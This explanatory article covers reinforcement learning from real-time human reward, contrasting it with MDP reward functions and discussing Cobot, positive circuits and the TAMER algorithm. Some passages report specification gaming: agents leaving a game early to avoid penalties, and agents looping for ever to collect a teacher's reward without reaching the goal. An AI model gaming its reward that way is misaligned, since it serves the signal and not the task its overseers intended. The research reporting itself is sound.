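# What a reward refers to: real-time reward from a human teacher compared with reward in a Markov decision process

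## Reward in a Markov decision process and reward from a person

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually a designer writes the reward in advance as a mathematical function. Since at least 2001, researchers have also let people give reward by watching the agent at work and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". A written reward function specifies exactly what each reward refers to, while a button press specifies little more than when the person pressed. Running the same algorithm on both can still seem natural, because the agent receives a number either way.

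### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R). A household robot carrying a cup on a tray across a room to a counter, past a table and a lamp, can illustrate each part.

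S is the set of states. A state s describes the whole situation at one time step and consists of features, each a measurable aspect of that situation. The errand has five features: which of twelve floor squares the robot occupies, whether the table is to the left or right of its path, whether the cup is upright or has fallen, whether the cup is full or empty, and whether the lamp is on or off. That makes 12 × 2⁴ = 192 states. A is the set of actions, here a slow step, a quick step, waiting, and setting down the tray. D is the distribution over starting states.

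T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a quick step with a full cup might leave the cup upright with probability 0.9 and topple it with probability 0.1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. How the robot reached the lamp doesn't affect the chance that its next step spills the coffee, unless the designer has included that history in the state.

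R is the reward function, and textbooks give it in three forms. R(s) attaches a number to a state, for instance +1 for every time step at which the cup is upright. R(s, a) attaches it to an action in a state, such as a small penalty for a quick step beside the table. R(s, a, s′) attaches it to a whole transition: −10 if the cup topples, +10 if it arrives on the counter. Averaging over the possible next states turns a reward on transitions into a reward on state and action:

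R(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′), summed over all s′.

If only toppling affects the reward for a quick step with a full cup, the step's expected reward is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

The form the designer picks for the reward function fully determines the reward's referent, meaning the thing the reward is about. The referent is one full state, one state and action, or one transition. The same input has the same expected reward on the first step and on the ten-thousandth, however well or badly the agent has behaved in between. The function has a value for the scene with the lamp on and a value for the otherwise identical scene with it off, and the designer has decided whether the two are equal. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) describe the same convention in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, in which rewards always pertain to the current state or the previous action and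 the reward signal is a stationary function of the environment.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π. A good policy brings a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a robot will receive its +10 on the sixth step from now and nothing before, its return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so the +10 would add nothing to the return until the robot was one action away from the counter.

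*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities based on the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, if a slow step beside the lamp has an action value of 6, a quick step has an action value of 4, and the policy picks each half the time, then the state value is 5. The slow step has an advantage of +1 over the robot's average behaviour there.

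An agent in an MDP still has one hard problem, credit assignment, which is easy to confuse with the problem of reference. When the cup reaches the counter, the +10 refers only to that last transition. But the careful steps past the lamp, much earlier, helped bring it about, and the agent has to work out how much each step contributed. In an MDP this is only a question about causes, because the designer has already settled what the reward refers to. An agent with a human teacher also has to work out what the reward refers to.

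### What one press leaves open

A human teacher can take the place of the reward function. For example, the robot slows down beside the lamp and passes the table with the cup full and upright, and the teacher presses "good" once. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* uses the term "human reward" for such signals of approval and disapproval once a system has mapped them to numbers. The robot receives only a +1 and the time of the signal.

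It can be unclear which moment the teacher's press refers to, because people need time to judge what they have seen and more time to move a finger. If the robot takes two steps a second and the teacher needs one to two seconds to respond, the step that pleased her was two to four steps ago. She may also have been responding to a longer stretch, such as all the steps between the table and the lamp, rather than to any single step.

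It is also unclear what she was judging. It could be a state (the cup is upright), an action (the robot took a slow step), or the policy as a whole (the robot has stopped rushing past furniture). It could even be a step the robot has not yet taken, if she pressed because it was turning towards the counter and she wanted it to carry on. When Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 volunteers to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, many of them rewarded what the robot was about to do, although the instructions described the signal as feedback. A signal about what the agent should do next is called guidance, and no part of the MDP represents it. The researchers identified three intentions behind the signals people sent through this one channel: feedback, guidance and motivation.

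Knox and Stone have a little evidence on whether human reward refers to states or actions. They tried eight ways of using models of two trainers' rewards to help a reinforcement learner with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb one of them. The method that kept only what the trainer's signal implied about states, and discarded what it implied about actions, had the least effect. They tentatively conclude that human reward mostly ranks the actions available in a state and carries little information on how good the state is. They add that this result could be an artefact, because the trainers had been working with a system that made no use of judgements about states and may have adapted to it.

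Even if the robot knows that the press referred to its state beside the lamp, it still has to work out which features of that state the teacher was rewarding. The teacher presumably cared that the cup was upright and not that the lamp was on, but the +1 arrived with all five features in view. If the robot credits the complete state, it learns nothing about the same scene in the dark, and if it credits the lamp, it will seek out lit rooms. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the agent's representation cannot express what the person is trying to teach. If the teacher liked how level the tray was, and no feature records the tray's tilt, the robot cannot find the reason for the reward among its five features.

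These uncertainties multiply. Even if the robot knew that the teacher was judging a state, her press could refer to any of the 31 non-empty subsets of five features. If it could also refer to any of the last five steps, there would be 5 × 31 = 155 possible readings. An MDP supplies a number at every step, including zeros, but the teacher pressed only once. Her silence at the other steps is also ambiguous, because she may have seen nothing to remark on or may have been looking elsewhere.

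The teacher's press becomes a function of the state again if the state is enlarged to include her attention, memory and mood. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalises feedback in roughly this way. It conditions each piece of feedback on a state of the person, which can include what she knows and how tired she is, and on states of the interface and the agent. This restores consistency in theory, but in practice the agent cannot observe most of the added information, and it still cannot tell from one press whether the cup or the lamp was the reason. The paper also gives every piece of feedback a target as well as a measured value, and it describes matching feedback to actions as a challenge in itself.

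### Knox and Stone's contrast

Knox and Stone argue that reward in a Markov decision process and reward from a human teacher are each strong where the other is weak, and they illustrate this with chess. A typical reward function for chess gives +1 for a move that wins the game, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate or any move that does not end the game. This signal is sparse, since the agent rarely receives a number that separates good play from bad. It is also delayed, because a blunder on the twelfth move earns the same 0 as the best move available, and the agent learns nothing about either until the game ends. But the signal is flawless by definition, because together with the transition probabilities it determines which policies are optimal, and there is no further standard by which it could be wrong.

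A person watching the same game can object to the blunder as soon as she sees it. She has a model of where the move leads, so her single press reflects the move's long-term consequences, and it is delayed only by the short time she needs to judge the move and press. With the tray, she can press "bad" when the robot speeds up with a full cup, before anything has spilled. Her feedback is also flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

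Knox and Stone's earlier results in Tetris and Mountain Car are consistent with this account. Agents that learned from human trainers did far better at first than agents that learned from MDP reward alone, but many of the latter overtook them as the number of training episodes grew.

Reward in a Markov decision process is "flawless" only relative to the task that the reward function defines, which may not be the task the designer had in mind. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases in which agents earned high reward by unwanted means, such as leaving a game early to avoid negative rewards. Whether a human teacher's reward is "rich" depends on what it is taken to refer to. When Knox and Stone state the learning problem formally, they stipulate signals that are "correlated with the trainer's assessment of recent state-action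 pairs", so they assume that the teacher is judging an action in a state, and that the action was recent. If the teacher instead pressed to urge the robot on towards the counter, her press was just as informative, but about something else, and an agent that attributes it to the last step will quickly learn the wrong thing.

### Five views of the press

The problem of reference is most acute when human feedback is direct, real-time and evaluative. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) sorts human feedback by whether the person addresses the agent directly or is only observed by it, whether the feedback comes in real time or before or after the agent acts, and whether it evaluates or instructs. The press beside the lamp is direct and comes in real time, and the button's label makes it evaluative, whatever the teacher meant by it. In its simplest version, such feedback is a scalar,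 a single number for how desirable the behaviour is. It can be used alongside a coded reward or without one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes signals that supplement the task reward, signals that replace it, and guidance that is close to reward but does not quite count as it.

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish early methods that learned directly from human rewards from later ones, familiar from the training of language models, in which a person typically picks the better of two finished outputs. In a well-known 2017 experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, people chose between pairs of clips of simulated behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The clip marks out the behaviour being judged, so the choice can only refer to moments within it, but which features the person judged is still uncertain. Only a scalar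 reward given in real time leaves the moment, the kind and the features all open.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that the interpretation of human feedback determines how the agent uses it to improve its policy. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers usually equate the feedback with a quantity that reinforcement learning already has, and that each choice of quantity leads to a different learning method. They sort these methods into two groups, according to whether the feedback resembles a reward or a value. The grouping is not firm. They put Advise, an algorithm from 2013, with the methods that treat feedback as reward, but *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* says that Advise interprets feedback as direct labels on the policy.

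A finer division gives five views of the press. The first treats it as an ordinary MDP reward, so the agent should act to collect as much of it as possible over time. The second treats it as a label on the last few steps. The label already includes the teacher's opinion of their consequences, so the agent can learn to predict it and choose the action with the highest prediction, as the TAMER system does. The third treats it as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour, so "good" means better than what the robot usually does here. The fourth treats it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants, so the agent should estimate how probable that press would be under each policy she might have in mind. The fifth concerns the content of the state more than the timing of the press, and holds that a reward can depend on some features, such as the cup, and not on others, such as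 the lamp.

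## The first view: an ordinary reward to be added up

The most direct way to use a teacher's presses is to treat them as the reward R in a Markov decision process. "Good" becomes +1, "bad" becomes −1, silence becomes 0, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return, as it would if a programmer had written the reward function. The designer can use existing algorithms, and their guarantees still apply. For instance, in a task with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, standard methods converge on the best policy for any fixed reward function.

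People do not always supply a fixed reward function. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Pilarski and colleagues trained a prosthesis controller by treating human feedback as ordinary reward, with +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. The controller learned useful policies from a consistent trainer and poorer ones from an inconsistent trainer.

The main attraction of this view is that the teacher only has to judge states, while the agent does the planning. A teacher who wants the cup on the counter could press "good" (+1) whenever the cup is there and ignore everything else. Because of discounting, that +1 is worth more the closer the robot is to the counter, so the robot can find its own route by moving towards higher values. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list the possible benefits: less training, behaviour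 better than any the teacher knows, and a robot that finds another route when something blocks the usual one, because the reward is still at the counter. An agent with a discount factor of 0 has none of these benefits, and its teacher has to approve or disapprove of individual steps, which Knox and Stone call micromanaging.

They also point out that an algorithm can be guaranteed to find the policy that collects the most human reward, and that policy can still be bad at the task the teacher had in mind.

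### Cobot

An early trial of this view took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat, move between rooms and act by typing verbs such as "hug". In 2001, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in *Cobot* on a software agent that spent most of its time in LambdaMOO's Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic of conversation in one of four ways, begin one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which users sign up to a phrase), comment on the room's mood, or introduce two users to each other.

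Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. It had nine possible actions and credited each signal to the one it had taken most recently. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions, as it would with any MDP reward. Knox and Stone later learned from Isbell that the discount factor was 0.7, which means a reward five actions ahead keeps about 17 per cent of its value.

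Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues expected different people to want different things and didn't want the few most active trainers to determine how Cobot behaved for everyone. Separate learning also kept the state space small, which mattered because feedback was scarce.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 signals or fewer. For the great majority, Cobot learned a policy close to random choice. The most active trainer, "User M", gave 594 signals and clearly preferred roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. "User S" preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for S chose them with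 probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards M's tastes when M was in the room. A few users' preferences depended on the state. One user, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

So an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from human signals, but Cobot is weak evidence that the signals should be added up. Its actions were single remarks with mostly immediate effects, and M's policy amounts to "make roll calls". An agent that treated each signal as feedback on only its last remark would probably have learned much the same policy.

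Cobot also made mistakes about what a reward referred to that no MDP reward could cause. Besides its nine actions, it had an older, hand-built ability to answer users who addressed it. A user who hugged it for a funny answer was rewarding the answer, but the algorithm credited whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently. Isbell and colleagues treat such signals as noise.

Cobot's average reward fell during the experiment, whereas a rising average is the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of the same experiment, plots the average with punishments subtracted and again with every signal counted as positive. Both fell, even for M and S, whose preferences Cobot was learning well. The paper offers two explanations. Users get bored, so a remark that amused them in May could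 annoy them by August, and satisfied users stop bothering to give feedback. The second explanation is a serious problem for adding up the signals, because if silence counts as 0, a contented teacher looks the same as one who has left the room. An agent that maximised the sum would favour behaviour that kept people giving feedback over behaviour that left them content.

### Positive circuits

Summing rewards causes worse problems in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Suppose a robot is on the square next to its goal. If it enters the goal, the teacher gives +1 and the episode ends. If it steps back, she gives −0.2, and if it then steps forward again, she gives +0.5. She has ranked the moves sensibly, with entering the goal best, approaching it good and retreating bad.

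Let V be the value of stepping back and forth for ever. One lap takes two steps and returns the robot to where it began, so

V = −0.2 + 0.5γ + γ²V, which gives V = (−0.2 + 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.25 / 0.19, or about 1.32. Entering is worth 1, so the best policy is never to enter.

| Discount factor | Value of looping for ever | Value of entering | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 1 | enter |
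| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1 | enter |
| 0.9 | 1.32 | 1 | loop |
| 0.99 | 14.8 | 1 | loop |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | loop |

The switch happens where the two values are equal, at γ² + 0.5γ − 1.2 = 0, or γ ≈ 0.87. A larger reward for entering the goal can help when γ is below 1, but at γ = 0.99 the teacher would have to give about +15. At γ = 1, the usual setting for tasks that end at a goal, no finite reward would be enough.

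Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A circuit is any behaviour that brings the agent back to where it started, such as walking round in a circle, and it is positive if the rewards along it add up to more than zero. If the agent does not discount future reward, one positive circuit anywhere in the task is enough to keep it from the goal.

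The trouble comes from the zero that follows the end of an episode, which the teacher never gave but which the agent compares with the rewards she did give. If she had been sterner and given 0.5 less for every move, entering would earn +0.5, stepping back −0.7 and stepping forward 0. Looping at γ = 0.9 would then be worth −3.7, and the robot would go straight in. Its behaviour would reverse even though the differences between her rewards for the moves stayed the same. A programmer writing a reward function chooses the zero point deliberately, but a person with two buttons has probably never thought about it.

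Most people give more positive reward than negative. In Thomaz and Breazeal's cake-baking study, about 70 per cent of the rewards were positive. Knox and Stone looked back at 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained agents on Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game.

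### What happened when the discount factor changed

Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had avoided the problem, apparently without identifying it. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare with programmed reward functions. Systems that learned from people had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, and TAMER had used 0. The prosthesis controller used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its value.

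Their first test used the 19 Mountain Car trainers. From each trainer's earlier presses, they built a model that predicted the person's reward for any action in any state. They gave this model to a reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward function R, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The algorithm practised for 4,000 episodes, each ending when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every trainer, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent with a discount factor of 0. In the five failures the researchers watched, each car looped through roughly the same states.

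These trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and they might have given different rewards to an agent that looked ahead. In the second test, people therefore trained agents live at the discount factor being tested. A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, at least 19 moves from the start. Recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, were told to use "reward and punishment", in whatever way they chose, to teach the frog to reach the water as fast as possible. Training stopped after five arrivals or 300 steps.

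An agent might do badly in such an experiment because it is a poor learner, which would reveal nothing about how to interpret the presses. To rule this out, Knox and Stone used an algorithm that they later named VI-TAMER. One part, taken from TAMER, continually fits a model R̂(s, a) of the teacher's reward. The other part is value iteration, a standard planning method, which goes through every state and applies the update

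V(s) ← the largest value, over actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over all s′.

The agent knew the transition probabilities in advance, and at each step it took the action that maximised the expression on the right. The maze was small enough for the agent to sweep through all the states about 40 times during each 0.8-second step, so it nearly always had the best policy for the presses it had received so far. If it still failed to find the water, the cause was the objective it was trying to maximise.

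Knox and Stone kept data from 42 trainers, between 7 and 10 at each of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), though not those at 0.7. At each discount factor, the trainers whose agents never reached the water all gave a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any trainer whose agent did. This fits the explanation, though the groups are small. Some trainers adapted to the discount factor. Every trainer at 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

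This adaptation often wasn't enough. The maze is small enough to check for positive circuits exactly, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half had created a circuit. (Knox and Stone give a lower share, 66.7 per cent, in a summary of the experiment a year later, but that is the figure they had first reported for trainers whose reward was mostly positive.)

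### Tasks that do not end

If the false zero at the end of an episode causes the problem, one remedy is to let the task continue past the goal. In a continuing version of the maze, a robot that reaches the water is moved back to the start, and the rewards it earns afterwards count towards the value of reaching the water.

The earlier example shows the effect. Suppose the start is three steps from the square next to the goal, and the teacher gives +0.5 for each step forward. Entering now earns +1 and then the chance to do the trip again, so at γ = 0.9 its value is

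V = 1 + 0.5(γ + γ² + γ³) + γ⁴V ≈ 6.5.

Looping is still worth 1.32, so the robot enters. How generous the teacher is overall no longer matters either, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to every policy's return and leaves their order unchanged.

Knox and Stone first reported the experiment in 2013, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, and analyzed it more fully in an article the following year. They kept data from 107 trainers, 20 to 23 at each discount factor. This time agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Only agents with a discount factor of 1 did worse, which is expected, since undiscounted sums are generally meaningless in a task that never ends. Generosity in trainers was no longer a handicap, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below, generous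 trainers were more successful than the others.

If agents perform equally well, there is no reason to prefer one that plans, so Knox and Stone tested whether the successful agents had learned anything beyond the route. They first started each agent from ten squares off the best path, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 successful agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares. Agents trained with lower discount factors did so less often, though the agents may have had different amounts of experience of those squares. Knox and Stone then blocked the best path two squares from the water, so that the agent had to find another way. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 did, compared with only one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

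This is the best evidence for the view. Some agents used the teacher's presses to work out where the goal was, then planned a route that nobody had taught them, which is what the view's supporters hope for. But ten of the 19 failed when the path was blocked, even though the maze had only 30 squares and the agent had an exact model of where each move led.

The experiment also can't show that the trainers meant their rewards to be added up. As Knox and Stone note, a trainer might give +1 for each move she would have made herself and −1 for any other, and some trainers described doing something like this. In a continuing task, an agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards would still learn her policy, even though she meant each reward to judge only one move. Other researchers have since run experiments, described later, that test more directly whether teachers expect their rewards to be added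 up.

Making the task continuing corrects for a teacher who gives too much reward everywhere, but it doesn't help when the teacher rewards the wrong step too much. If the teacher in the example grew excited near the goal and gave +3 for the last step before it, then at γ = 0.9 stepping back and forth would be worth about 13.2 and completing the trip repeatedly about 11.8, so the robot would again stay outside.

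### When the agent cannot update every state

VI-TAMER works because it can revise the value of every square dozens of times between moves. That is impossible in a larger task, and most practical algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone built such a version, aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current square and updates only the squares on them. They compared the two in the continuing maze at a discount factor of 0.99, with 22 trainers for VI-TAMER and 19 for aVI-TAMER. The median number of steps before the agent first reached the water was 70 with VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER.

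Positive reward again appears to be the cause, but through a different mechanism. All values start at 0. The teacher has mostly praised the agent where it has been, so updates push the values of nearby squares above 0. Squares the agent has never considered stay at 0 and look worse. The agent therefore returns to familiar squares, which raises their values further. It doesn't get near the water, so the teacher never has the chance to reward it there. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since they show that many distant squares were never updated.

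Starting every value high would push the agent to explore, but it would spend a long time doing things the teacher had already punished, and she might reasonably conclude that it was ignoring her. Knox and Stone suggest starting the values at an estimate of the average reward instead, but do not test the idea.

Making the task continuing helped these agents much less. In the maze, aVI-TAMER performed about the same in both versions. Learning may have been more stable in the continuing version, where four of 11 agents slipped back to a worse route after an episode of the shortest possible length, compared with seven of nine in the version with an end (p = 0.09). The researchers also repeated the Mountain Car test as a continuing task, again with an algorithm that updates unevenly. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but it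 still declined as the discount factor rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

A final experiment added a black pit that lay closer to the start than the water did. In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because an agent that receives only negative reward maximises its return by ending the episode as soon as possible. With the pit added, that agent jumps into the pit instead of going to the water. The same problem arises if a designer makes all human reward negative in advance, since this assumes that every ending is good. With 59 trainers and a discount factor of 0.99, VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. In the version with endings, the uneven aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits, which would mean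 that it did better at the task because it was worse at maximising the teacher's reward.

For practical systems, Knox and Stone advise using a low discount factor and treating planning with human reward as a research problem. At a discount factor of 0, the agent no longer adds up rewards over time, and the teacher's presses only label its actions. In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone remark that if 0 proves to be the right setting in general, "human reward" may be the wrong name for the signal.

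## The second view: a label on the last few steps

In the second view, each human reward is a complete judgment of recent behaviour, and the agent only has to work out which steps it covers. A teacher who presses "bad" when the robot speeds up with a full cup has already taken the likely spill into account. Adding later presses to this one would count the same consequences twice, so the discount factor should be 0 under this view.

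Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use checkers to argue for this view, much as Knox and Stone later used chess. They conjecture that an agent can therefore use supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* assumes this and describes human reward as a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of behaviour.

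### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this view and published a first version in 2008. TAMER works in a Markov decision process without the reward function R. In place of R there is H(s, a), the reward the teacher would give for action a in state s. The agent cannot observe H directly, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, from her presses.

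At each time step, the simplest TAMER agent does four things:

1. It reads any reward h that the teacher has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the reward that Ĥ predicted and adjusts Ĥ to make the error smaller.
3. It observes the state s and computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the robot is beside the table with a full cup, and Ĥ is 0.8 for a slow step, 0.1 for waiting, −0.2 for setting down the tray and −0.6 for a quick step. The robot takes the slow step. It does no planning, and it does not predict which square the step leads to or what reward it might receive there.

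The agent behaves as the teacher wants if Ĥ ranks the actions in every state as H does, even if every predicted value is wrong. Adding 0.5 to all her rewards leaves the ranking unchanged, so the positive circuits that trap agents under the first view do not arise.

Generous rewards can still do harm because untried actions start at 0. If the teacher gives +0.2 for a mediocre action, the agent will keep choosing it over a better one it hasn't tried. People tend to praise more than they punish, and in earlier tests of TAMER this tendency grew as the robot improved, according to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025). Most TAMER agents don't explore on their own, so they depend on punishment from the teacher to make them try something else.

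Silence means something different here than it did for Cobot. The simplest TAMER agent skips the second step when the teacher does nothing, so it treats silence as no information rather than as a reward of 0. A satisfied teacher can therefore stop giving rewards without undoing what she has taught the agent.

Knox and colleagues also tried predicting reward from the state alone, which produced no appreciable learning. They explain that a teacher who can reward only states has to rank all the states correctly, whereas a teacher who rewards actions just has to make the best action in each state score highest. The second task is much easier for the tray robot, which has 192 states and four actions.

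### Matching a press to steps

The teacher can judge each action before the next one begins if the agent acts slowly enough, but not if it takes several steps a second. The agent then has to estimate which step she meant. TAMER does this with a delay distribution, f(t), which describes how likely it is that a press refers to an event t seconds earlier.

Knox and colleagues based the shape of f on a 1984 psychology study, in which William Hockley measured how long people took to search a set of items, make a judgement and press a button. Their response times roughly follow a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. Nobody responded in less than about 0.3 seconds, so events that close to the reward get no credit.

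Suppose a step began at time t_s and ended at time t_e, and the press came at time t_f. If the press refers to something in that step, the delay was between t_f − t_e and t_f − t_s. The weight of the step is the probability of a delay in that range:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s.

For example, suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. The range of delays is 0.6 seconds long, so a step's weight is its overlap with that range divided by 0.6. If the teacher presses just as a step ends, the weights are as follows.

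| Step | How long before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.8 s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0–0.3 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| One before | 0.3–0.6 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| Two before | 0.6–0.9 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Three before | 0.9–1.2 s | none | 0 |

The weights add up to 1 and are sensitive to timing. If she presses a tenth of a second later, the weights of the same three steps become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the step that has just begun gets a weight of 0.

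The calculation weights each step only by how long ago it happened and how long it lasted. A toppling cup is far more likely to prompt a press than one more slow step, but the two get equal weight if their timing is the same.

### Two ways to learn from the weights

The designer must also choose a loss, because the weights alone do not determine what the agent learns. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the agent learns by reducing it. The original TAMER algorithm and its best-known successor use the same weights in different losses.

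In the original, the agent multiplies each step's prediction by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the press:

loss = (h − Σ wⱼ Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ))².

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, compare every step with the press separately and then weight the errors:

loss = Σ wⱼ (h − Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ))².

Suppose the teacher gives +1, and the current predictions for the three steps, newest first, are 0, 2 and 0. The original loss is zero, because ½ × 2 = 1 matches the teacher's +1, so the agent changes nothing. Deep TAMER's loss is 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1, so the agent moves all three predictions towards +1.

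When the weights add up to 1, Deep TAMER's loss equals the original loss plus the weighted variance of the predictions, so it adds a penalty when predictions differ between steps in the same window. Warnell and colleagues hypothesise that their version better reflects the intuition that a reward applies to individual steps, but they do not test the two losses against each other.

A simple case shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the teacher thinks every slow step deserves +1 and every quick step −1, the robot mixes the two at random, and each press refers to one step, with the probabilities in the table. With enough presses, the original loss leads to predictions of +1 and −1. Deep TAMER's loss leads to about +0.39 and −0.39, because each step is also trained on its neighbours' labels. The slow step still has the higher prediction, so the robot behaves correctly. But if a bad action usually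 comes between good ones, their labels can raise its prediction above that of a better action.

A third version of TAMER divides the value of each press among the steps. A press of +1 would give the three steps labels of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If the teacher pressed again straight away, TAMER would add each step's share of the second press to that step's label. Knox used this version for the robot described below.

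### Tetris, Mountain Car and a robot

TAMER's first success was in Tetris. Its human-trained agents peaked at their third game, clearing an average of about 66 lines a game. In a comparison by Knox and colleagues, the best competing method at that point cleared five lines, and three others cleared none in their first hundred games or more. The best early competitor peaked at 50 lines, but the other three eventually did much better, and one averaged 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games.

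These results support learning from a teacher's judgments, but they provide little evidence about the delay distribution. A Tetris agent can take two seconds or more to place each piece without seeming slow, so the teacher has time to judge each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, as described earlier, human-trained agents also had a large early lead. By the time of the robot study, researchers had also used TAMER to balance a pole on a cart and to play simplified soccer.

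*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* reports the first use of TAMER on a physical robot, the wheeled Nexi. The robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Its state had two features, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer could move around the room. Knox himself was the trainer, and he held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

The robot predicted the reward for an action by averaging the labels from similar situations in which it had taken that action. It shrank the average towards zero when those situations were less similar to the current one, so that a few early punishments would not permanently stop it from choosing an action.

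Knox taught Nexi five behaviours with the same algorithm, changing only the rewards he gave and how he moved the object. Going to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. Stopping at a conversational distance from it took 9.5 minutes, and turning away from it took 5.9. In "toy tantrum", which took 4.7 minutes, the robot turned from side to side unless the object was in front of it. In "magnetic control", which took 7.3 minutes, it moved as if the object were pushing it from behind. The last four behaviours were quicker to teach partly because Knox had gained practice and found a better teaching strategy by then.

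As in the example, the delays were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, but the steps were much longer. Moving forward and staying still each lasted 1.5 seconds, and turning lasted 2.5. The designers had made the matching easy by slowing the robot down. With steps of 1.5 seconds, the range of possible delays falls entirely inside one step for 60 per cent of possible press times.

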